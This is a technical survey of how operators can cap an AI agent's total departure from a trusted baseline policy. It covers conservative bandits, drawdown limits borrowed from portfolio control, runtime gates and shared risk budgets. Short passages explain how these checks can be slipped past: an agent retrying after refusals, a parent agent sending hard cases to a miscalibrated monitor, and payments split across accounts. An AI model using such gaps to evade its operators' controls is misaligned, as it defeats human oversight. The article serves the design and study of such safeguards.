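# Capping how far a deployed AI agent can depart in total from a trusted baseline

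## What it means to cap an agent's total departure from a baseline

An AI agent is a program that takes a series of actions toward a goal, such as steering a vehicle, running a trading account or choosing what a company's website shows. When an operator brings in a new agent, an older system is often already doing the job acceptably. That system may be a controller, hand-written rules or a procedure that engineers have tuned for years. The operator can let the new agent act while keeping a running total of how far it has departed from what the older system would have done. If the total comes near a preset limit, control returns to the older system.

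A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each situation, either one action or a probability for each available action. The *baseline* is the policy whose behaviour people already accept as safe, and the *fallback* is handing control back to it. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a fictional company whose manager wants a learning algorithm to choose the contents of the landing page. The existing page brings in decent revenue. The manager suspects that a better page exists, but the company needs cash and cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. An unconstrained algorithm would experiment wildly at first, while one that always shows the existing page would learn nothing about the alternatives.

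*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a simpler switch from control engineering, called the Simplex architecture. A high-performance controller runs the system until something threatens the safety conditions, and then a verified baseline controller takes over. Unlike this switch, which reacts to present danger, a cap on total departure also depends on the past, so many small losses add up.

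### A six-step example

The operator scores each step with a number called the reward. The agent's *lead* is its cumulative reward minus what the baseline would have earned by the same time. Suppose that over six steps the agent's reward differs from what the baseline would have earned by +3, +4, −2, −3, +1 and −4. Its lead after each step is then 3, 7, 5, 2, 3 and −1.

The *running peak* is the highest value a quantity has reached so far. Here the lead reaches 7 at step 2 and stays below that afterward. *Drawdown* is how far the present value is below the running peak, and *slack* is how much more loss a cap allows at a given moment. The table follows two caps over the same six steps. The first is a *shortfall cap*, which limits how far the agent's cumulative reward may fall below the baseline's, or below a set fraction of it. In this example, the lead may not fall below −5. The second cap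 limits the drawdown to 5.

| Step | Difference from baseline | Lead | Running peak | Drawdown | Slack above the floor | Slack under the drawdown cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| 2 | +4 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 12 | 5 |
| 3 | −2 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| 4 | −3 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| 5 | +1 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| 6 | −4 | −1 | 7 | 8 | 4 | −3 |

The lead never reaches the floor and ends 4 above it. The drawdown equals its cap after step 4 and exceeds it at step 6, where the fall from the peak is 8. Early gains offset later losses when the limit is a floor, but not when it is a drawdown cap. An agent with a lead of 1,000 could lose 1,005 before it reached the floor.

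To prevent a breach, the operator has to stop the agent before any step that could cause one. Suppose no single step can lose more than 4, and the operator lets the agent act only when the slack is at least 4. The agent then never falls back to the baseline under the floor, but it does under the drawdown cap after step 3, when the slack is 3. From then on the baseline acts, so the difference at each step is zero, the lead stays at 5, and the slack stays at 3. The agent never regains control unless somebody changes the rule. *On Data-Driven Drawdown Control with Restart Mechanism in Trading* (Hsieh, 2023) notes a similar effect in trading, where a drawdown-capped policy near its limit behaves like a stop-loss order, which closes a losing position and may miss the recovery.

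### What to count

Designers of a limit choose what to measure, how to add it up and how firmly the limit must hold. Lost reward is only one of the things they could measure.

A cap can also apply to a separate safety cost. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, worked with simulated walking robots that incur one unit of cost for each time step in which they exceed a speed threshold. The budget was 25 units per episode, which is one complete run of the task and lasts at most 1,000 steps. This kind of tally starts from zero and isn't compared with the baseline's own cost. Unless the designer subtracts that cost, the baseline matters only because control returns to it.

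A designer can also measure how far the agent's action probabilities have moved from the baseline's, regardless of consequences. The usual measure is *KL divergence*, the log of the ratio between the agent's and the baseline's probabilities for an action, averaged over the agent's own actions and expressed in units called nats. A *density-ratio cap* instead limits how many times more likely the agent may make any outcome than the baseline does. The two measures can differ greatly for rare events. If the baseline takes a disastrous action once in a million steps and the agent takes it once in a thousand, with all other actions keeping the same relative probabilities, the KL divergence is about 0.006 nats per step and the density ratio for the disastrous action is 1,000. Neither measure needs a reward function, which makes them attractive when nobody can write down a good one.

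### How to add it up

The simplest limit applies to each step separately. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) points out a strength of this approach, which is that low cost at one step cannot offset excess cost at another. But small losses can add up without ever breaking the limit. An agent that falls short of the baseline by 0.1 on each of 1,000 steps loses 100 in total while staying well within a per-step limit of 5.

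Adding up rewards from the start reveals the slow loss. Wu and colleagues required the agent's total reward to stay, at every step, above a fraction 1 − α of what the baseline would have earned. If α is 0.1 and the baseline earns 10 per step, this floor rises by 9 per step, so each step the baseline runs adds 1 to the slack. Falling back to the baseline therefore restores slack, whereas in the six-step example it only left the slack unchanged.

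Because the budget refills, an agent can later perform very badly without breaching the limit. Most methods in this line of work run the baseline early to build up a budget and use it for experiments later, as *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) observes. With the numbers above, 1,000 steps on the baseline allow the agent to earn no reward for the next 111 steps without a breach. The 2023 paper prevents this by applying the limit to each episode separately, so that good performance in one episode does not permit worse performance in the next.

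Measuring the fall from the running peak prevents past gains from offsetting later losses. Finance usually expresses this fall as a percentage. *On Control of Drawdown* (Hsieh, 2026), for example, divides the fall from the peak by the peak. A percentage works for an account that opens with money in it, but an agent's lead starts at zero, and the fall from 7 to −1 in the example would be a drawdown of 114%. The absolute distance is therefore a more natural measure for a lead. *SAHOO* (2026), a framework for AI systems that improve themselves in repeated cycles, also uses a running peak. It estimates the probability that quality in the next cycle will fall more than a set tolerance below the best quality of any earlier cycle. This estimate is weaker than a cap because it only forecasts the risk of a fall.

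### How firmly the limit holds

A limit can hold on average, with high probability, or on every run, and these guarantees differ greatly. In a simple example from Tetteh and Fleming, a policy has zero cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost of four times the budget. Trained agents show the same pattern. On one of Tetteh and Fleming's simulated navigation tasks, the CPO algorithm averaged a cost of 19 per episode overall and 139 in the worst tenth of episodes.

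A bound that holds "with high probability" often does not cap the total in a single run, because it may be a bound on an average. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability over the randomness of learning, every policy the learner tries has an *expected* cost within the budget, but states explicitly that any single run may still exceed it. Cheng (2026), in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, likewise bounds the average rewards of the actions taken and leaves out the noise in the rewards actually received.

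In *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) considered requiring that the reward actually received never fall below a fraction of the baseline's. They rejected this requirement as impossible because even the best policy can have a run of bad luck while the baseline has a run of good luck. Allowing for luck would take an extra margin that grows with the square root of the number of steps, so the limit would become looser the longer the agent ran. They settled for a condition on expected reward, given the policies the agent has used so far, that holds with high probability.

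Hsieh's portfolio setting nonetheless allows a *pathwise guarantee*, a bound that holds on every single run. The trader knows the worst possible return for the next period and can shrink the investment until even that return loses no more than the slack. Investing nothing leaves the account exactly where it is, but few baselines for AI agents are as steady as holding cash.

### Enforcement in deployment and penalties in training

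Whatever designers count, they can apply the limit in either of two places. One is the training process. A common method subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward in proportion to how far its total exceeds the budget, and adjusts the penalty rate until the average total is near the budget. After training, nothing checks the agent's actions. With neural networks, this method does not guarantee that even the average stays within the budget. Tetteh and Fleming evaluated three such algorithms on the same navigation task, again with a budget of 25, and the finished policies averaged totals of 47, 48 and 55.

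The other place to enforce the cap is at the moment of action. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, divides the remaining safety budget by the number of remaining steps and blocks any proposed action that would use more than the result. With 15 units left and 500 steps to go, an action may use at most 0.03 units, and the method lowers this limit further in dense traffic. The rule keeps even a badly trained agent within budget, provided that the estimate of what each action uses is accurate and a substitute action within the limit exists. It can also be much stricter than the total budget requires. If every violation uses a whole unit, as with the walking robots, the rule blocks all violations even though 15 units remain.

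A prediction, rather than a total of past losses, can trigger a fallback. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Cohen, 2026), the agent hands control to a safe mentor whenever its predicted future value drops below a fixed threshold.

### Where the ideas came from

Shortfall caps grew out of safe exploration, the part of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) that tries to avoid harmful outcomes while a learner experiments. In 2016, Wu and colleagues found no earlier theoretical treatment of the problem in that literature. They studied conservative bandits, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among fixed options, one of which is the default. In 2020, Garcelon and colleagues extended the idea to settings where each action changes the situation that follows.

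Drawdown control comes from finance. Hsieh traces its central rule to Grossman and Zhou, who showed in 1993 that an investor under a drawdown limit should put money at risk in proportion to wealth above a floor that rises with the running peak. This work includes no AI agent or baseline policy, although cash plays a role similar to the baseline's. Applying the theorems to an agent's lead therefore requires justifying whatever the portfolio model assumed.

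Caps on action probabilities resemble a penalty used in training language models. Developers who tune a model by reinforcement learning commonly penalise its KL divergence from a reference model, usually the version they started with, to stop it from drifting into strange outputs that happen to score well. This penalty applies only during training, so a cap on the deployed agent needs a separate mechanism.

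### What has to be true for a cap to work

The baseline has to be safe, because an agent that copies a harmful baseline step for step keeps a lead of zero and never exceeds the cap. Cheng's method needs a fallback with a certified non-negative reward. Without one, the agent must stop as soon as no action passes the test.

It must be possible to return control to the baseline. In a bandit problem, the default option is just as good after a bad experiment as before it. Garcelon and colleagues warn that in other problems the agent may have moved into a state that the baseline would never have reached, and from which even the baseline recovers poorly.

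Enforcing the cap requires a known bound on the loss from the next step. In the six-step example, the operator could keep the agent within the drawdown cap only because no step could lose more than 4. A loss of 6 at step 3, with 5 of slack left, would have broken the cap before anyone could react.

Enforcing the cap requires measuring the departure. The agent's rewards are recorded, but there is no record of what the baseline would have earned on steps it did not take, so in practice the departure is an estimate. The reward may also omit the harm that people care about, in which case even an accurate total would not protect against it.

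The agent also must not adapt to the limit. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a safety check that wrongly admits an unsafe action 5% of the time. If the agent proposes ten unsafe actions and the check's errors are independent, the probability that at least one will get through is 40%. With fifty proposals, it is 92%. Many planners try again after a refusal, so this can happen even if the agent has no intention to cheat.

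## Proofs that cap the total shortfall against the baseline

Wu and colleagues gave the earliest proofs of a shortfall cap, for conservative bandits. In each round of a bandit problem, the learner chooses one of several options, called arms, and sees only that arm's reward. An arm's rewards vary around a fixed average. The learner knows the baseline's average, μ₀, because the company has run that option for years. It knows only that the averages of the other K arms lie between 0 and 1, and it can learn more about an arm only by trying it.

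The cap requires that, for every t, the average rewards of the arms played in the first t rounds add up to at least (1 − α)μ₀t. The learner therefore cannot exceed the allowed shortfall now because it expects to make up the difference later.

### How the learner decides when it can afford a trial

Without a cap, a standard method called UCB (for "upper confidence bound") works well. For each arm the learner keeps an interval that very probably contains the arm's true average, and it plays the arm whose interval reaches highest. Either that arm turns out to be good, or the trial narrows its interval and the learner soon moves on. Wu and colleagues add a check before each play and call the result Conservative UCB:

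1. Find the arm whose interval reaches highest. This is the proposal.
2. Add up a pessimistic total. Each past play of the baseline counts as μ₀. Each past play of another arm, and the proposed play itself, counts as the lower end of that arm's interval, or as 0 if the lower end is negative.
3. Play the proposal if the pessimistic total is at least (1 − α)μ₀t. Otherwise play the baseline.

If μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the floor rises by 0.45 per round. A baseline play earns 0.5 and so adds 0.05 to the slack. A learner with no information yet about the other arms must allow for a trial that earns 0, which would use up 0.45 of slack, so it needs nine baseline plays first. Playing the baseline in rounds 1 to 9 earns 4.5. The floor at round 10 is 10 × 0.45 = 4.5, so the learner can try another arm in that round even if it earns nothing.

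Offsetting one trial with zero reward takes (1 − α)/α baseline plays, regardless of the baseline's reward. That is four plays when α is 0.2 and 99 when α is 0.01.

Trying an arm uses less slack as the learner gathers more data that raises the lower end of the arm's interval. Once the lower end reaches 0.4, another play of that arm uses only 0.05, which a single baseline play restores. Above 0.45, each play adds slack. The learner also recalculates its earlier plays of the arm using the new lower end, so it recovers slack that it had subtracted when it had less data.

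The cap holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number that the designer picks. The learner makes the intervals wide enough that, with this probability, every interval contains the true average in every round. The pessimistic total is then never above the true total, so any proposal that passes the check keeps the true total above the floor. If a proposal fails, the learner plays the baseline, which always adds αμ₀ to the slack.

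Baseline plays can make room for later risky trials only because the limit is cumulative. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) instead requires the expected reward in each round to be at least (1 − α) times the baseline's. Under that rule, earlier baseline plays can't offset a trial that might earn nothing, so the learner can use only actions it already has grounds to think are nearly as good as the baseline.

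### What the cap costs

The usual measure of a learner's performance is *regret*, the reward it would have earned by always playing the best arm minus what it did earn. A cautious operator could simply play the baseline until the slack covers everything that UCB might lose over the whole run, and then let UCB loose. Wu and colleagues show that this multiplies the worst-case regret by a factor of about 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 in the example above. Conservative UCB only adds to it. Over n rounds its regret is at most of the order of

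√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀),

where L grows with the logarithm of n. The first term is what UCB would incur with no cap, and the second is the price of the cap.

The bound on the extra regret from the constraint comes from considering the last round in which the learner played the baseline. The check failed in that round, so the slack from all earlier baseline plays, αμ₀ each, was smaller than the losses the learner had to allow for on the other arms. Those losses are limited because UCB abandons a bad arm after a number of plays that depends on how far the arm falls short of the best one. Dividing the limit on the losses by αμ₀ then limits the number of baseline plays.

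No learner that respects the cap can avoid the penalty altogether. Wu and colleagues prove that every such learner has regret at least proportional to K/(αμ₀) on some set of arms. This holds even if the cap applies only to the final total, so enforcing it in every round adds no regret in the worst case, apart from the logarithmic factor.

These formulas describe growth, and their limits can be too loose to be useful for a run of ordinary length. In the simulations by Wu and colleagues, the baseline had an average reward of 0.5, the best arm 0.6 and three others 0.4. With α = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, their formula limits the baseline plays to somewhat more than 50,000, five times the length of the run. The simulations, which averaged about 4,000 runs per setting, are better evidence that the cap sacrifices little reward. The regret per round of Conservative UCB came close to that of plain UCB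 as the runs got longer. Estimating μ₀ made fairly little difference, and in the proof it only raises one coefficient from 6 to 7.

### Many actions and few features

A company that personalises advertisements cannot treat each pairing of visitor and advertisement as a separate arm, because there are too many pairings to try. In *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016) describe each action by a list of d features and assume that its expected reward is a weighted sum of those features, with weights unknown to the learner. The learner can then learn about many actions from one trial.

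The check has the same form as before. The learner uses past rewards to work out a set of weights that very probably includes the true ones. It proposes the action that looks best under the most favourable weights in the set, then uses the least favourable weights to recompute the total reward from all its past experiments plus the proposal. It plays the proposal if that total plus the known reward from baseline rounds still reaches the floor.

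The main result is that, for a fixed δ, the number of baseline rounds stays below a limit that does not grow with the length of the run. The limit can be large, because it grows roughly with the square of the number of features. If the designer picks a smaller δ for a longer run, as is conventional, the limit also grows slowly with the length of the run. The proof assumes that the baseline earns at least some fixed positive amount in every round, because playing a baseline that earned nothing would add nothing to the slack.

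When a proposal fails, the learner can play something other than the baseline. Wu and colleagues note that it could play whichever arm has the highest lower end, which adds at least as much slack as the baseline does. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) also lets the learner play arms other than the optimistic proposal and the baseline, and bounds the time after which it no longer needs these substitutes or the baseline.

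The accounting also works without numerical rewards. In *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026), the learner displays two options and observes only which one wins. Each round is scored by the better of the two options, so the learner can fall back by displaying the baseline alongside any other option, which raises the slack by at least α times the baseline's score. With high probability, the slack never becomes negative and all the fallback rounds come before a fixed time.

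### A cap on the rewards actually received

All these guarantees concern average rewards, so a run of bad luck can still drain the company's account. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2020) proves a pathwise guarantee, meaning that on every run and at every time, the total reward so far is at least (1 − α) times what the baseline would have earned.

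Their check is simpler than one that uses confidence intervals. The learner adds up its rewards so far and assumes that the next trial will earn 0, the lowest possible reward. If the total still reaches the floor, it plays whatever an ordinary bandit algorithm recommends, and otherwise it plays the baseline. Wu and colleagues had used the same check for the case where an adversary sets the rewards of the other arms. With the earlier numbers, the learner again plays the baseline nine times before its first trial. If that trial earns 1, the slack rises to 1.0, which is enough for two more trials even if both earn 0. Under Conservative UCB, a single reward of 1 would barely raise the lower end of the confidence interval.

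Du and colleagues prove that the cap adds only a constant to the expected regret, however long the run.

This seems to contradict Garcelon and colleagues, who rejected a cap on received rewards as impossible. The results differ because Du and colleagues assume a baseline with a known, constant reward, like a bank deposit, so a learner that has used up its allowed shortfall can always switch to the baseline and fall no further behind. They note that, with a small change to the check, the reward may also vary within a known range above zero. Switching gives no such guarantee when the baseline's results depend on luck and on the situation it inherits.

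### When actions change the state

An agent that drives a vehicle or manages a warehouse changes the situation it acts in next, so handing control back to the baseline does not restore the state the baseline would have reached by then. A failed trial can therefore be far more damaging than in a bandit problem.

Suppose a factory controller earns a reward of 0.5 per step in normal running. A bad experiment takes one step and the machine then needs 20 steps to recover, during all of which the controller earns nothing. With α = 0.1, the floor rises by 0.45 in each of those 21 steps, or 9.45 in total. The controller would need 189 steps of normal running to build up enough surplus above the floor to cover this. A check that looked only at the reward from the next action would have allowed the experiment after only nine steps.

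For this reason, Garcelon and colleagues warn that playing the baseline may not add to the slack immediately. Even the cap is hard to define. Comparing the two policies' long-run average rewards ignores what happens before they reach their long-run behavior. Comparing expected total rewards over every possible course of learning is more faithful, but the learner sees only one course and cannot estimate the others. Garcelon and colleagues therefore settled for expected reward given the policies used so far.

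The CUCRL2 algorithm chooses one policy for each block of steps. At the start of a block, it computes an optimistic policy. For this policy and every policy used so far, it then calculates the lowest long-run average reward consistent with the data, and subtracts the largest difference that the starting state could make to the total, in case the policy started in a bad state. If what remains is below the floor, the baseline runs for the whole block. Because a policy has to run until its block ends, the algorithm must also allow for the longest the block could last. It can do this because each block may be at most one step longer than the previous one.

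With high probability, CUCRL2 satisfies the condition at every step, and its regret grows at the same rate as without the cap. But the number of steps spent on the baseline can now grow with the square root of the length of the run. The proof also assumes that every policy, however bad, eventually gets from any state to any other, which excludes irreversible harm. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether a proof could avoid this assumption. If the task restarts from the same state after a fixed number of steps, the problem is much easier, and the number of baseline episodes grows only logarithmically.

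CUCRL2 was tested on a simulated stockroom that holds up to six items. The baseline ordering rule earned 0.565 per step and the best possible rule 0.603. Over 100 runs of 70,000 steps, CUCRL2 never broke the condition in the first 15,000 steps, the period checked, while the same learner without the cap broke it a significant part of the time. The test is mild because the starting state changes the baseline's total reward by at most 0.651, little more than the baseline earns in an average step, so it recovers from almost any state at once. The tested version also re-evaluated old policies with new data, which the regret proof does not cover.

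### A regret budget against a trusted solver

Several papers from 2026 apply this kind of accounting to AI agents whose internal workings nobody needs to trust. *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a system that already has a safe but slow way to decide, such as an optimisation program that schedules a battery. A language model or other agent drafts several steps at a time, and the system carries out as much of the draft as passes two checks. A verifier rejects any step that violates a hard constraint, and a second check limits how much more the draft may cost than the slow method's own plan.

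The cost check accounts for the inherited state directly, by including the solver's cost to finish from the state where the agent's draft ends. Suppose that running the solver from the present state to the end would cost 100. The agent drafts four steps that cost 20, after which the solver would need another 83. The total is 103, an excess of 3. If the tolerance τ is 0.04, the allowed excess is 4% of 100, or 4, so the system accepts the draft. If the solver had needed another 90 instead, the system would have tried a shorter part of the draft, and if no part passed, the solver would have taken the next step.

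Each accepted segment costs at most the drop in the solver's remaining cost plus the segment's allowance. The theorem follows from adding up these bounds. Each segment ends where the next begins, so the intermediate values cancel, and the total cost is at most the solver's cost for the whole run, plus the sum of the allowances and any excess from the solver's own steps. If the estimates of remaining cost can be wrong by up to ε, the bound grows by (2 + τ)ε for every accepted segment.

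The allowances can add up to a large total excess. In the battery tests, each run had 24 steps and each draft had four. If the remaining cost falls evenly and the system accepts six full drafts at a tolerance of 0.08, the bound permits a total excess of 28%. If it accepts 24 single steps instead, the bound permits 100%. The acceptance rule does not depend on the excess already accumulated, so an operator who wanted a fixed cap on the total would also have to track that excess.

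Measured costs were far below these bounds. Zhou and colleagues tested six language models, with 50 runs each. When the system executed the drafts unchecked, Google's Gemma-4-12B broke constraints in 98% of runs and the smaller Gemma-4-E4B did so in every run. With the checks, no run broke a constraint, costs were 2.0% to 9.4% higher than the solver's, and the solver ran 53% to 70% less often. On a harder problem, deciding which power plants to switch on over 48 steps, drafts from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B made runs 2.96 times faster on average, at an excess cost of 2.1%.

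The guarantee needs a solver that can produce a safe action from every state the agent might reach, and a verifier that predicts the effect of each action exactly. Battery scheduling comes close, but few tasks for general-purpose agents do. The guarantee also needs reliable estimates of remaining cost. Zhou and colleagues calibrate an error band on held-out runs of the solver, but the proof requires the states in those runs to be statistically like the states where accepted drafts begin and end, which the agent partly determines. For the bound to hold with 90% probability over 24 steps, the band must be right 99.6% of the time at each state, but their tests used coverage targets of 80% and 90%.

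### A toll on each action

Many agents work without a solver, in settings such as email, databases and payment systems. In *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, Chen (2026) borrows from insurance and compares each action with a safe default that a contract fixes in advance. For example, the default for sending an email is saving a draft, and the default for paying an invoice is preparing the payment for approval. The toll on an action is the risk of carrying it out minus the risk of its default. Risk here is a single number that summarizes the possible losses and may give extra weight to the worst ones. If an action is safer than its default, its toll is zero rather than negative, so it earns no credit.

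The agent starts with a budget. Before each action, a gate computes a cautious upper estimate of the action's toll. If the estimate fits within the remaining budget, the gate subtracts it and allows the action. Otherwise, the gate substitutes the default, blocks the action or asks a human. For example, an agent with a budget of 100 could make a payment with an estimated toll of 30 and then a database change with an estimated toll of 50. The gate would not allow a third action with an estimated toll of 25, because only 20 remains. Chen proves that if, with probability 1 − δ, every estimate is at least as high as the true toll, then with that probability the true tolls of the executed actions total at most the starting budget.

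Unlike the slack in a conservative bandit, this budget never refills on its own. An agent that keeps drawing on it will eventually be left with only safe defaults, however well it has performed, unless someone adds to the budget.

The theorem limits the sum of the risks as assessed beforehand, but not the actual losses. An action with a toll of 1 may have a tiny chance of losing 10,000, and the theorem still holds if that loss occurs. Chen calls the result a reserve accounting guarantee and explicitly does not claim that tolls improve outcomes. The condition on the estimates is also hard to meet, since they must be high enough for all the evaluated actions at once. The usual statistical calibration assumes that the agent's choices do not depend on the estimates, which is no longer true if the agent learns which actions have low tolls.

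A second theorem concerns agents that split a large action into small ones. Chen bases the total toll on the total exposure so far and charges each action the amount it adds to that toll, so splitting doesn't reduce the total. If the toll for a total exposure of x is x², one payment of 10 incurs a toll of 100. Ten payments of 1 incur tolls of 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19, which also add up to 100. This works only within one account that tracks the whole exposure, so moving some of the payments to a different account or session can still lower the toll.

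The paper reports no experiments. Chen's companion paper, *Insuring Every Action* (2026), tests the gate in several environments, measuring the share of actions with outside effects that it lets through at each level of reserves. In every environment, the gate refused actions when reserves were low and let more through as reserves rose. It let all of them through only where the tested budgets were large enough to cover all the demand. These results don't show how much harm the gate prevents.

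### A risk allowance shared among sub-agents

An agent can also start other agents, which can start more. If each had its own allowance, the total would grow with their number. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) gives the whole tree of agents a single allowance, expressed as a probability of catastrophe. Sub-agents can reason and test ideas without using any of it in a sandbox, where they cannot cause the specified harm. When one asks to do something that could cause that harm, such as deploying code, a governor assigns the request an upper limit on its probability of harm and subtracts that limit from the shared allowance. If too little remains, the governor refuses or asks for a narrower request. This method has no baseline policy, so the comparison is in effect with not acting.

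Under the theorem, the probability of any catastrophe in the whole tree is at most δ if each limit is valid and the limits add up to no more than δ. Five actions with a limit of 1% each use up an allowance of 5%. The bound holds whether the sub-agents fail independently or together because of a shared defect, since the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities.

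Wang also calculates the probability of a catastrophe in an idealised tree of agents that has no shared allowance to limit its growth. Each agent with authority to act has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. If each agent passes its authority on to 0.6 others on average, the probability of a catastrophe somewhere in the tree is 1.23%. At an average of 1 it is 9.68%, and at 1.4 it is 51.86%. Making each agent 500 times safer at an average of 1.4 lowers the probability only to 51.10%, because the tree often grows forever and some agent then eventually causes a catastrophe.

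A simulation of 200,000 episodes compares two rules for sub-agents, one that counts them against the allowance when they start and one that counts them only when they act. The allowance was 5%, and each counted sub-agent used 1%. Counting at the start limited the parent to five candidates, while counting only when they acted let it generate 14, the number that worked best in the tuning runs, and activate only the most promising one. The average net value of the result rose from 0.697 to 0.737. Wang invented the candidates' quality scores for the simulation, so the gain illustrates the accounting and does not estimate what real agents would achieve.

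The theorem holds only if the limits are valid for the requests that reach the governor. In Wang's counterexample, half of all candidates are harmless and half cause harm with probability 2%, so a monitor that reports 1% for every candidate is right on average. But if the parent agent tends to pass on the difficult cases, and these are the harmful half, each approved action carries a 2% risk while the governor subtracts only 1% from its allowance. After five approvals, the governor has used up its 5% allowance, but the true probability of a catastrophe is 9.6% if the failures are independent. The theorem therefore requires each limit to account for all the information that led to the request. Wang gives no method for producing such limits, and says that a learned monitor would need to be calibrated on requests selected in the same way as those it will face in deployment.

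## Proofs that cap the fall from a running peak

A shortfall cap lets an agent lose everything it has gained. Suppose a supplier changes its data format, and an agent that was ahead of the baseline starts to lose 1 per step against it. A drawdown cap of 5 triggers the fallback after about five steps, however large the lead was, while a floor at −5 triggers it only after the agent has lost its whole lead and fallen 5 below the baseline.

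A drawdown cap also guarantees a shortfall cap of the same size. The lead starts at zero, so its running peak is never below zero, and a lead that stays within 5 of its peak can't fall below −5. The drawback is that past success doesn't give the agent more room for later losses, so it can never lose more than 5 from its current position, however large its lead.

### The rule from portfolio control

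Grossman and Zhou's 1993 rule for investors and the work of Cvitanić and Karatzas that followed in 1994 both assume continuous trading. The investor can sell a little more each time wealth slips toward the floor and has nothing at risk on reaching it. AI agents, like real traders, act at separate moments, and a large loss can occur between decisions. In the 2026 paper on drawdown, Hsieh warns that the continuous-time results do not carry over directly, and cites a 2005 proof by Klass and Nowicki that the Grossman–Zhou rule is not optimal in discrete time.

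Hsieh and Barmish (2017), in *On Drawdown-Modulated Feedback Control in Stock Trading*, found the exact condition for separate moments and called it the drawdown modulation lemma. Let V be the present value of the account, P its running peak and d the largest drawdown allowed, as a fraction. The account must stay at or above (1 − d)P, so the amount it can still lose, called the cushion, is

C = V − (1 − d)P.

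If the trader invests an amount u and the worst possible return is a loss of a fraction ℓ, the account can lose at most uℓ in the next period. It therefore stays above the floor whatever happens exactly when uℓ ≤ C, which means

u ≤ C/ℓ.

Suppose an account peaked at 100, is now worth 90 and has a drawdown limit of 20%. The floor is 80, which leaves a cushion of 10. If an investment can lose at most 25% in one period, the trader may invest up to 10/0.25 = 40, or 44% of the account. Investing 50 could lose 12.5 and leave the account at 77.5, below the floor.

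Checking against the old floor is enough, because a return raises the floor only by setting a new peak, where the drawdown is zero. An account that starts within the limit and passes the check in every period stays within the limit on every run. The check is also necessary, because a trader who fails it will breach the limit if the worst return occurs. The proof requires only a known bound on the worst return, and returns need not be independent or follow a fixed pattern.

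Hsieh's 2026 theorem extends the condition to several assets, trading costs and bounds that change over time. The worst combined loss plus the cost of trading must not exceed the cushion. In the example, a cost of 1% of the amount invested lowers the maximum from 40 to 38.5. The theorem also shows that every safe choice is the cushion multiplied by a mix of investments that could lose at most 1 in total. A trader can therefore choose such a mix by any method, and multiplying it by the cushion makes it safe.

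Scaling to the cushion also allows much larger investments than a fixed fraction does. Suppose a trader always invests the same fraction of the account and must stay within the 20% limit over ten periods. The worst return could occur in all ten periods, so the fraction can be at most about 9%. A trader who scales to the cushion can start with 80% invested and cut back only after losses. Hsieh proves that, if returns in different periods are independent, the best cushion-scaled policy has an expected return at least as high as that of any fixed-fraction policy under the same limit.

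Hsieh and Barmish tested the rule on Tesla's share price with a drawdown limit of 5%. The bound depends on the worst possible daily return, which nobody knew, so they estimated the range of returns from 60 trading days in early 2014, when the largest fall was 4.9%. They invested only about 55% of what this estimate allowed, which left room for a one-day fall of 9%. Over the next 60 trading days, the account grew by 0.5% and its drawdown reached about 5%. A trader who maximised expected growth without a limit would have gained 13.6%, with a drawdown of 22.5%. One stock over 60 days is weak evidence of typical returns.

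Where no such estimate is safe, the rule becomes much stricter. De Franco, Nicolle and Pham (2020), in *Discrete-time portfolio optimization under maximum drawdown constraint with partial information*, assume that prices can fall by any amount short of 100%. The investor may then put no more than the cushion into risky assets, which lowers the limit in the example from 40 to 10, and may neither borrow nor sell short. The investor estimates the unknown average return from prices, but the limit stays the same whatever the investor comes to believe. The paper uses neural networks to find a good policy within this limit for a model market with three risky assets, so a learned policy can operate under a hard drawdown limit, at least in simulation.

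### From an account to an agent's lead

These theorems do not cover AI agents, so applying the rule to one is an extension of them. The agent's lead replaces the account, and an absolute cap D replaces the percentage. The slack, which is D minus the current drawdown, replaces the cushion. If the agent can lose at most b to the baseline in one step, it may act only when b is no larger than the slack. The proof is the same as before. Either the next step sets a new peak and the drawdown is zero, or the peak stays the same and the lead falls by at most b.

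The bound b is harder to justify for an agent than for an investor. An investor who buys shares with cash can lose only the amount invested, even if the company fails. For an agent that can delete a database, the loss from one action has no natural limit, and without a bound the agent can never act under the rule. If several agents run at once, their combined worst losses must fit within the slack, as must the combined worst losses on an investor's assets.

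The bound must also cover losses that continue after the agent falls back to the baseline. In the earlier factory example, the bad experiment lowers the lead by 10.5, and 10 of that comes after the first step, when the baseline may already be in control. The operator would need to count the whole 10.5 as the possible loss from that one action.

Under a drawdown cap on the lead, running the baseline adds no slack, unlike in a conservative bandit. This is why the agent in the six-step example, with 3 units of slack left, is locked out from step 4 on.

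In finance, interest on cash eases this problem slightly. In Hsieh's 2023 version of the lemma, a trader with no cushion left can still risk the interest that the account is about to earn. With 1% annual interest and a worst daily loss of 25%, the trader can invest about 0.01% of the account. An operator could imitate interest by adding a little slack for each step that the baseline runs, but the cap on the fall would then grow over time.

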